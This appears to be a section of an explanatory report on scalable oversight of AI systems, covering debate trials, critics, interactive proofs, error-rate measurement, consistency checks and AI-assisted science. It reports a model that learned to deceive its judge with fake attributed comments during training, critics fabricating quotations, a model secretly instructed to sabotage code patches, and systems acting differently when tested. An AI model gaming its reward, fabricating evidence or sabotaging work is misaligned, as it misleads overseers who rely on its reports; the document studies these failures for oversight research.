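The early trials gave mixed results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't make people more accurate on questions about long stories. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when skilled human debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but not when GPT-4 debated. A 2024 study found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when the text was hidden in the same way. In another 2024 study, on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, debate didn't consistently beat having them answer by themselves.

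Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage also shrinks when judges can read the story. So some of the benefit probably came from debaters finding the right passage, which a good search tool might also do. They add that many of the trials made consultancy look worse than it is, because the adviser had to defend an assigned answer, often a wrong one. An operator's adviser would normally argue for the answer it had reached.

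### One critique from a better-informed system

In their own trial, Elasky and colleagues let the adviser defend its own answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They scored the judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

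| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debate compared with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small differences could be due to chance. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, so part of it came from the wording. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

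Comparing each critic with an unaided judge, who saw only the solution, explains why only three of the pairs succeeded. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge who read the critic did about as well as the critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, so it had no extra accuracy to pass on.

Those two judges also checked solutions themselves less often after a debate. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 82 per cent of the time after hearing a single adviser, but only 31 per cent of the time after a debate. In the remaining debate cases, it mostly summarised what the two sides had claimed. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The pairs where debate worked also had the most capable models.

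Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. For checking a finished answer, most of the benefit of a debate therefore came from one independent criticism, which takes much less work than a full debate.

### Training with a critic

Debate may matter more during training, when a system has thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A fixed, weaker model judged the solutions, and its verdicts were the reward. The team used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

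When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to deceive it, and the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, the model was inserting comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic in about 90 per cent of cases.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when the team trained a model directly on the correct answers. Adding the critic raised the peak by only about two points, but accuracy then stayed close to that peak. This stability is more useful than the gain, because an operator with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

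The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless the designers restrict them.

They also tried a judge that couldn't reason before answering. The critic then made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the proposer reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the ordinary judge. Replies had made no difference with the ordinary judge, so rebuttals may help mainly when the judge can't work through the problem.

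This was a research run. No laboratory appears to have said that it uses debate to train or check a released model. The closest reported practice is in mathematics. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training in which one model criticises a proof and a second model criticises that criticism.

### A trial with 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people, using ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of up to 100 words. The team balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general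 subject.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent in a second group, which questioned a single adviser that had to defend the wrong statement half the time. These results give some support to the title's claim that people correct their judgements through debate. However, the percentages correspond to only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve.

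People were right more often when they felt sure. In a larger pool that included people from the group discussions, 61 per cent of all judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those made with at least 75 out of 100 confidence. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the more confident, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

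The same trial used AI models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, chose correctly 85.3 per cent of the time before reading anything and 78.9 per cent afterwards, a fall that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

An operator who simply accepted Claude Sonnet 4's answer would have been right far more often than a person who read a debate between two stronger models. This comparison assumes that the model is trying to answer correctly. Debate is meant for cases where the operator can't assume this, but in this trial people who read debates were still wrong about two times in five.

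### Steering the judge with accurate reports

A judge can reach the right verdict in a debate and still be misled about something else. Suppose a system correctly argues that a composite bridge support is safe, and every test it cites happens to come from the same manufacturer. The judge decides correctly about the support, but may also conclude that this manufacturer is the best one.

Holland and colleagues study this in the doubly-efficient protocol. The judge overrules the proposer only if a stated probability is off by more than a small tolerance, about 0.17 percentage points when K is 1. Within that margin, the proposer can shade its reports in either direction and still win. Each distortion is very small, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

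They propose that the critic also look for small errors that persist in one direction over several rounds. This narrows the margin but gives the judge more work, and it limits only the kind of steering they studied. Because the result is about a mathematical model of debate, it shows that accurate debaters have this freedom, but not that AI systems use it.

### Questioning a single system

Debate needs two systems that don't cooperate, which an operator may not be able to guarantee, so some researchers have gone back to a single prover. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats a person questioning one language model as the verifier in an interactive proof. The setup resembles consultancy, except that the system's eloquence has no bearing on whether the person accepts its claim. The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and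 every check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim however the system answers.

One example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule breaks only one of 100 requirements, a few random checks will probably miss the problem, so she would do better to check all 100.

The method is useful when a test makes errors easy to see. A person checking the product of two 100-by-100 tables of numbers could redo a million multiplications. Or she could multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results, which takes about 10,000 multiplications and some additions. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five tests, each with a new random column, at most about 3 per cent of the time.

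Zhang and colleagues also allowed for human mistakes, which cause more false rejections as the number of checks grows. They assumed rather than measured the effort each check takes. In their simulations, a second language model replaced the person. The answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

In Guan and colleagues' method, an operator saves the system's state, asks it a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The system has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. This lets the operator question one system as if it were several witnesses in separate rooms, which she couldn't do with one person.

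The method applies to results that rest on many small judgements and would still hold if a few of them were wrong. For example, a system may claim that a company broke a law, based on thousands of judgements about separate records. If the claim can be false only when more than 1 per cent of those judgements are wrong, about 500 random checks will almost certainly find a wrong one if the claim is false, as in Dinur's version of 3-SAT. Rewinding stops the system from changing its account of the other records once it learns which ones the judge has chosen.

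One test involved up to 67 million small judgements, which came from a simple image classifier instead of people. The verifier typically needed about 76 of them to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. That is possible only if a false result requires roughly 30 per cent of the judgements to be wrong, so the test tasks must have tolerated many errors.

The verifier doesn't have to trust any system, which is an advantage over debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also uses a single prover and doesn't use rewinding, but the verifier has to do more work. Rewinding fails if the system can keep notes somewhere the operator doesn't restore. The operator can rule this out on her own machines, but if she rents the system, she has to trust the company that runs it.

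### Facts the judge cannot look up

The debate about invoices ended with a number the judge could look up. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the pixels shown to the judge were real. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

This is why facts that people don't know may be harder to handle than long calculations. Debate can reduce a calculation of any length to one step that a person can check. But a debate about the composite bridge support might depend on whether its resin loses 2 per cent of its strength in ten years or 20 per cent. If one system argues for 2 and the other for 20, more rounds won't help the judge unless one of the systems can cite a measurement.

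Lechner and colleagues, who think an AI system's advantage lies mostly in such facts, also study how systems learn from a judge who is sometimes wrong. In some of the problems they construct, a learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but if k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to d times k. In ordinary training on labelled examples, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. These are worst cases, but they suggest that debate may be unusually sensitive to a misinformed judge.

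They also find problems that two systems can learn if they cooperate in using the judge's verdicts, but not if each tries only to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a practical version, in which two systems that disagree work out together where they differ, and tests it against debate and against two separate advisers. For the bridge, the systems might agree that the answer depends on the resin and tell the office which measurement to make, but the office would still have to age the resin.

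## Measuring how often the checking fails

An operator who checks answers with debate, an AI critic or a panel of specialists needs to know how often the method fails. She can find out only by trying the method on answers that someone already knows to be right or wrong.

A check has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Both have to be measured, because a check that passes every answer or rejects every answer still has one error rate of zero.

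### The same check on easier and harder questions

The operator most wants to know how many of the answers she accepts are wrong. This depends on the two error rates and on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose a check passes 95 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and the system gives 1,000 answers.

| | 90% of answers right | 50% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
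| Right answers accepted | 855 | 475 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 200 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 89.5% | 67.5% |

If an operator tests the check on routine questions and then uses it on hard ones, the share of bad answers may rise from one in 22 to almost one in three, even if the check works as well as before.

The last row shows another trap. On the harder questions the check passes 67.5 per cent of the answers, although only half are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that people often report this kind of pass rate as if it were the system's accuracy. If s is the share of right answers that the check passes, f the share of wrong ones it passes, and P the overall pass rate, the true accuracy is

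A = (P − f) / (s − f).

Here that is (0.675 − 0.4) / (0.95 − 0.4), or 50 per cent. With this check, a system that was always wrong would still pass 40 per cent of the time, and the pass rate overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than about 89 per cent of the time.

The operator estimates s and f from answers that people have graded, and a small sample gives a rough result. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers graded by hand, the corrected figure of 50 per cent could be off by about ten points either way, however many more answers the check grades. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same on new questions as on the hand-graded ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when an AI judge does better on some parts of a test than on others, and allows for separate error rates in different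 parts.

### Sandwiching

Measuring how often a check fails requires questions that somebody can grade, but the operator wants to use the check on questions that nobody can grade. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts use the method being tested to try to get correct answers from the model, without help from the experts, who grade the results only at the end.

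For the bridge office, people with no engineering training might check support designs with the help of an AI critic, and engineers would then grade their verdicts. The non-experts are in the position engineers would be in with a more capable system. If the grades are poor, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that works the first time, because in real use no expert will grade the verdicts afterwards.

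Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first trial, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with a language model in any way they liked. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

| Share of answers right | Exam questions | Stories |
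|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with its best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These scores come from a trial that was easier than real oversight. The team used existing answer keys in place of experts and showed participants the right answer after every question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Each of the two tasks had five participants, and the team excluded the best one from each because that person had outscored the model without help. This is defensible, since the design calls for non-experts, but it left only four people per task.

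The participants' most confident answers best indicate what an operator would have accepted. When the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was right on 81 per cent of exam questions and 88 per cent of story questions. If an operator had accepted only those answers, about one in five of the accepted exam answers would have been wrong. Bowman and colleagues say the method isn't good enough for high-stakes use.

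Later trials with people were less encouraging. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, neither opposing arguments nor guided research gave people an overall advantage. Other researchers, as in several of the debate trials, have used a weaker AI model in place of the non-expert, which is cheaper but doesn't show how people would do. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) replaces multiple-choice questions with a task in which a non-expert steers a model as it writes software requirements. It measures how far the result falls short of what expert supervision achieves. This task is closer to an operator's real job because the non-expert, like the operator, can't fully state what she wants.

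### Planted and annotated errors

An answer key records whether an answer is right, but not where the error is in a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer rejects a branching bridge support because it looks odd, when the real flaw is a shallow foundation. An answer key would mark her verdict correct, but she would also reject the same support on a sound foundation.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. For most of the collection, specialists marked or described each error. The paper tests whether AI models can tell if a solution is flawed and whether they can name the flaw.

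Some models were much better at recognising that a solution was flawed than at naming the flaw. On science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at naming the flaw. The best model named the flaw in 69 per cent of flawed science solutions, 80 per cent of medical ones and 87 per cent of mathematical ones. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for a wrong reason. In these cases, the best model found the real problem 40 per cent of the time and human experts found it 26 per cent of the time, although the experts may partly have disagreed about what the problem was.

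Experts are also a less reliable standard than sandwiching suggests. Several clinicians had helped to establish the answer key for the medical solutions, but a single clinician named the flaw in only 34 per cent of the flawed ones. A study that relied on one expert to grade the non-experts could therefore have missed many of their mistakes.

A Claude model decided whether each description of a flaw matched the specialists', which may have favoured certain ways of writing. Recchia and colleagues also caution that the errors in their study may differ from those of a deceptive model or one trained to win debates. Some came from experts or models asked to introduce a mistake, and an error made up on request may be easier to spot than one that remains after an honest attempt to get everything right.

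An operator can also plant errors in her own material. Suppose she hides 50 mistakes in a set of bridge drawings, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 12 genuine ones. If genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found 80 per cent of both, so there were 15 genuine mistakes and three remain. More than three probably remain, because she can plant only the kinds of mistake she has thought of, and the engineer who forgot about scour would not have tested whether her reviewers notice its absence.

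### How many answers to sample

An operator can also estimate how often the system is wrong by picking answers at random and examining each one thoroughly. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, the chance that 299 random ones are all correct is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. So if she examines 299 and finds no error, she can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

To get the limit down to 0.1 per cent, she needs about 3,000 answers with no error. When a sample contains no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers examined, which also gives the earlier figure of three errors in a thousand. If she wants to allow for one error in the sample, she needs 473 answers for the 1 per cent limit. She has to choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed beforehand, because someone who keeps sampling until the numbers look good will eventually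 get a good result by chance.

The calculation assumes that she recognises every wrong answer she examines. If she misses 40 per cent of them, she needs 498 answers with no error found instead of 299. False rejections cause more trouble if nobody can determine whether a rejected answer is really wrong. Suppose her check rejects 60 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. It will reject 5 per cent of all answers if none are wrong, and 5.55 per cent if 1 per cent are wrong. Telling these rates apart takes roughly 4,700 answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to adjust the limit for a judge like this, using error rates estimated from a small graded set, but a half-point mistake in the estimated false rejection rate would hide the difference.

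Even with a perfect examiner, the limit fails in some of the cases that matter most for a very capable system. The errors may be concentrated in questions that nobody can check. Suppose one question in ten is uncheckable, so the operator draws her 299 answers from the rest. She has shown that fewer than 1 per cent of the checkable answers are wrong, but all the uncheckable ones could be wrong, which would make the overall error rate as high as 10.9 per cent.

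The questions may also change, because operators tend to give a system harder work once it has done well on easy work. A sample of answers about plain concrete columns is little guide to answers about composite supports.

A system might also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposed picking the sample only after the system has answered, so that it can't know in advance which answers will be checked. This is only a partial fix. If the system can tell which questions people are able to check, it could answer all of those carefully and mislead people only on the rest, and no random sample of the checkable questions would reveal it.

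### Contradictions as evidence

An evaluator can ask several related questions and look for contradictions between the answers, even when nobody knows the right answer to any of them. Suppose a system gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the evaluator can't tell which.

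In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Yet doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). A beginner can see that this is a mistake. When the researchers searched for mistakes instead of drawing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many of the larger ones.

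They also tested language models on forecasts and legal decisions. They asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse criminal record. When GPT-4 estimated the probabilities of an event and its opposite, they often didn't add up to 100 per cent, and for 10.9 per cent of such pairs the total was off by more than 20 points. Telling it to consider both versions of the question together cut this share to 2.9 per cent, but made its answers to reworded questions slightly less consistent. A developer can therefore remove the contradictions that a known check detects and leave others in place.

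Finding no contradiction in a system's answers proves very little, although finding one does prove that something is wrong. Suppose a system assumes that the resin in a composite support loses 2 per cent of its strength in ten years, when the real loss is 20 per cent. The loads, repair dates and costs it works out from that figure can all agree with one another and still all be wrong.

Consistency can still be useful for comparing systems. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that some kinds of contradiction correlated strongly with inaccuracy across the forecasters it tested. But *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found the opposite in medicine, where the models that applied concepts most consistently were more prone to a set of known mistakes than others with similar medical knowledge. An operator needs questions with known answers to find out which pattern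 holds for her kind of question.

The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in each run. On hard science questions, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 per cent of cases, and in 48 per cent of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, when prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28 per cent of its high-agreement cases. Agreement was some evidence of a right answer for every model, but the evidence was weakest for the model whose answers agreed most. Nobody had recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent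 but not more accurate.

Asking a model the same question several times may be less informative when the model reasons at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, on five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38 to 51 per cent. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so voting over several answers didn't become less useful overall. But the remaining mistakes were more consistent, so an evaluator who trusts agreement would be more likely to accept them.

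### When the system is stronger than its checker

The tests so far measure one checker against one system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how success changes as the system becomes more capable than the checker. They had language models play four games in which a "guard" tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard wins with probability

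1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50 per cent, and a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

Each model had a general rating, from a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and separate ratings as guard and opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues expected a model's game rating to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line with general ability, then level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. A simple counting game showed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they fitted lines and compared the slopes to see which side gains more from extra ability. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the game about hidden flaws in code, the opponent gained more. Stronger models' flaws were no harder to spot but more often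 worked as intended.

They then considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. Once that model is trusted, it checks a still stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. The table gives their predictions for the best number of steps when the final system's general rating is 400 points above the first guard's.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Predicted success |
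|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the one secret enemy among them by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is the highest rate, but it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows, and debate's settles near 50 per cent.

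These percentages are extrapolations from the fitted lines, and they assume that the steps of a chain don't affect one another. The opponents were ordinary models told to play a part, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. The study is better evidence that the outcome depends heavily on the task than for any particular success rate. An operator can still use its idea by testing a check with several increasingly strong systems and seeing how quickly its error rates rise.

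### A guarantee that depends on feedback

An operator who can't predict a check's error rate might instead adjust the check as she uses it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a method for this with a mathematical guarantee. They designed it for AI systems that act, but it also fits an operator choosing among several answers.

One option must always be a harmless fallback, such as declining to use any of the answers. Several weak checkers score every option. The method adds up how far each option's scores differ from the fallback's, multiplies the total by a caution level, and subtracts the result from the option's apparent usefulness. It then picks the option with the highest remainder. If that choice turns out to be harmful, caution goes up, and if not, it goes down a little:

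new caution = old caution + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, η sets the size of the adjustments, and the loss is 1 for a harmful choice and 0 for a harmless one. With α at 5 per cent and η at 0.3, a harmful choice raises caution by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless choices cancel one harmful one, so caution stays level only if one choice in twenty does harm. If harm is more frequent, caution rises until the method always picks the fallback. The average rate of harm therefore can't stay above α, even if someone chooses the questions to make the method fail.

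Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 programming tasks. A Claude model wrote three patches for each task, and in about half the tasks it was secretly instructed to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker Claude model scored the patches without knowing what kind of flaw to expect. With a 5 per cent target, the method chose a sabotaged patch in 5.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 55 per cent when it always took the most thorough patch. Most of this safety came from giving up the better patches, so the method solved only 14.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 29 per cent for the most thorough patches and 12 per cent for the fallback, a quick patch that was never sabotaged.

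The guarantee assumes that the operator learns after every choice whether it did harm. The proof allows for random errors and limited delays in this feedback, but not for harm that nobody discovers. If the ageing theory for a composite support is wrong and nobody finds out for thirty years, the method records thirty years of harmless choices and becomes less cautious. The guarantee also requires a harmless fallback, and checkers that score every other option at least slightly differently from it. It limits only the long-run average, and Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, where the first failure may be the one that matters.

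### From checkable questions to the others

All these measurements rely on questions that somebody can eventually grade. Bad results generalize more reliably than good ones to questions that nobody can grade. If lay judges accept a system's wrong answers about contract law after twenty minutes of research, there is little reason to expect them to do better on subjects that lawyers don't understand either.

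Whether a good result carries over to unchecked questions depends on why they went unchecked. If an operator has time to redo only 299 of 10,000 long calculations, a random sample is a fair guide to the rest because they are no different in kind. If she can't check an answer because it depends on facts nobody knows, the same ignorance may have caused the system's error and kept a critic or a debater from finding it. The error rates could then be much worse than those she has measured.

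She can look for warning signs by sorting the graded questions by difficulty. Suppose a check passes 5 per cent of wrong answers to easy questions, 10 per cent to moderate ones and 20 per cent to hard ones. The average of about 12 per cent would be a poor forecast for even harder questions. If the rate were 5 per cent at every level of difficulty, she would have better grounds, though not proof, for relying on it for slightly harder questions. Specialists who can each rule out only some answers can extend the graded range to harder questions, and Yin and colleagues show how to combine many of these partial verdicts with a few full ones.

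Past that range, the operator may not recognise a failure when she sees one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the question of what a person should do when a system trained with one of these methods seems to be misbehaving. The method may have failed, or the system may have understood something she hasn't. The bridge office can use its measured error rates for the composite support's stress calculations, but should treat them as a best case for the theory of ageing.

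## Answers that only experiments or later events can settle

The office cannot determine by proof or debate how much strength the resin in the composite bridge support loses in ten years if existing observations fit both a 2 per cent loss and a 20 per cent loss. Answering that question takes new observations, as does finding out whether a drug helps patients or a new tax changes what people buy.

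A system that only answers questions can't test or inspect anything itself, so people have to choose a test, run it and report the result accurately. Suppose the office soaks samples of resin for a year, but a technician dries them before measuring their strength. The dried samples have lost 2 per cent of it, while wet ones would have lost more. If the office reports only "2 per cent after a year in water", the system will base its next answer on a figure that is too low for a support standing in a river.

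### One cycle with a drug for blindness

In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a full cycle in which people did all the laboratory work. They gave Robin, a system built from language models, the name of a disease that commonly causes blindness, dry age-related macular degeneration. Robin reviewed 151 papers and ranked ten possible mechanisms. Some cells in the retina swallow and digest worn-out material, and Robin's preferred hypothesis was that a drug that made them swallow more might treat the disease. Robin then searched about 400 papers and listed 30 existing drugs that might do this.

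Robin proposed feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells. The researchers instead used beads that light up once a cell has swallowed them, which were easier to obtain. They tested Robin's top five candidates and uploaded the measurements. One candidate, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more. Robin's literature search had already found a paper reporting this effect in cells from human donors.

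Robin then suggested measuring which genes became more active in cells treated with Y-27632. A gene that helps cells get rid of cholesterol was three times as active as before. In the next round Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma medicine approved in Japan. Like Y-27632, it blocks ROCK.

Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which cells to leave out, such as dead ones, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that these choices can affect the conclusion. Both analyses favour the drug, but a system that bases its next steps on the larger figure will greatly overestimate the drug's effect if the smaller one is right. Robin can repeat an analysis ten times and combine the results, but this doesn't help if it makes the same poor choice every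 time.

The journal *Nature* published the study in May 2026. *Robin*, a note for the developer's website (Ghareeb, 2026), mentions further tests on retinal cells taken directly from people. Nature Asia reports that the treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. So far the evidence comes from cells in a dish, and nobody knows whether the drug would help patients keep their sight for longer.

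### How many proposals held up

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests of a Google system that generates hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. The table shows result counts for both this system and Robin.

| Task | Proposed | Tested | Result in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin: blindness, first round | 30 | 5 | Y-27632 taken further |
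| Robin: blindness, second round | at least 10 | 10 | Ripasudil did best |
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drugs | 30 | 5 | 3 slowed leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | at least 3 | 3 | 1 slowed leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drug combinations | at least 7 | 7 | 2 worked better together in both cell types tested, 4 in only one |
| Co-Scientist: targets for treating liver scarring | at least 3 | 3 | 2 reduced scarring in miniature livers |

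These counts don't measure how often the systems are right. Experts chose which of Co-Scientist's proposals to test, so some of the credit may be theirs, and nobody tested the 25 leukaemia drugs they passed over. The counts also include no comparison with drugs that experts picked without the system. For a laboratory looking for leads, three successes out of five may still be worth the effort.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models designed proteins meant to stick to 15 targets. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked overall, but the success rate for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Two outside laboratories ran the tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, though Anthropic reported the results itself.

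Success in cells is also weak evidence of success in patients. Binimetinib, one of the three leukaemia drugs that worked, slowed most of the leukaemia cells at very low doses, but an earlier trial had found that it did little on its own for heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had a particular mutation. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to patients at the start of treatment instead, which the cell tests can't evaluate. KIRA6, the drug with no earlier evidence, halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while non-leukaemic control cells needed 180. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750, so a dose strong enough for them would slow the control cells even more.

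*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests saying of such a result that Co-Scientist proposed candidate treatments, and that some of those selected acted against particular leukaemia cells in the laboratory, under expert guidance. "Co-Scientist discovered new leukaemia treatments" claims more than the evidence supports.

Some proposals fail checks that need no laboratory work. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked three hypotheses about radiation from an AI system called Kosmos by comparing the genes it named with genes picked at random. Kosmos had claimed that five genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation damage. About 76 per cent of random five-gene sets were related to the response at least as strongly as the set Kosmos named, so the data did not support the claim. A set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer had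 mixed results.

The third hypothesis named two genes. In Nusrat and Nusrat's test, one did no better than a typical random gene, while the other, CDO1, did better than all but 0.39 per cent of random genes. They count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, but they tested it on the same data Kosmos had used. Since some random genes did as well as CDO1, a search through that data for strong relationships would find such genes even if none of them mattered. Measurements from new cells would be a fairer test.

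### The new materials of 2023

An experiment can't settle a question if people or software misinterpret the result. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

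Leeman and colleagues, a group of chemists, reviewed the products in 2024 and concluded that none of them was a new material. The automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. The predictions also assumed that each element has its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share positions at random. Many of the materials reported as new were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

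The powders existed, but their identity was disputed. The software searched the X-ray patterns for the predicted structures, so a mistake in the prediction could carry over into the check. Specialists who knew about structural disorder had to re-examine the patterns.

### What Claude contributed to an enzyme discovery

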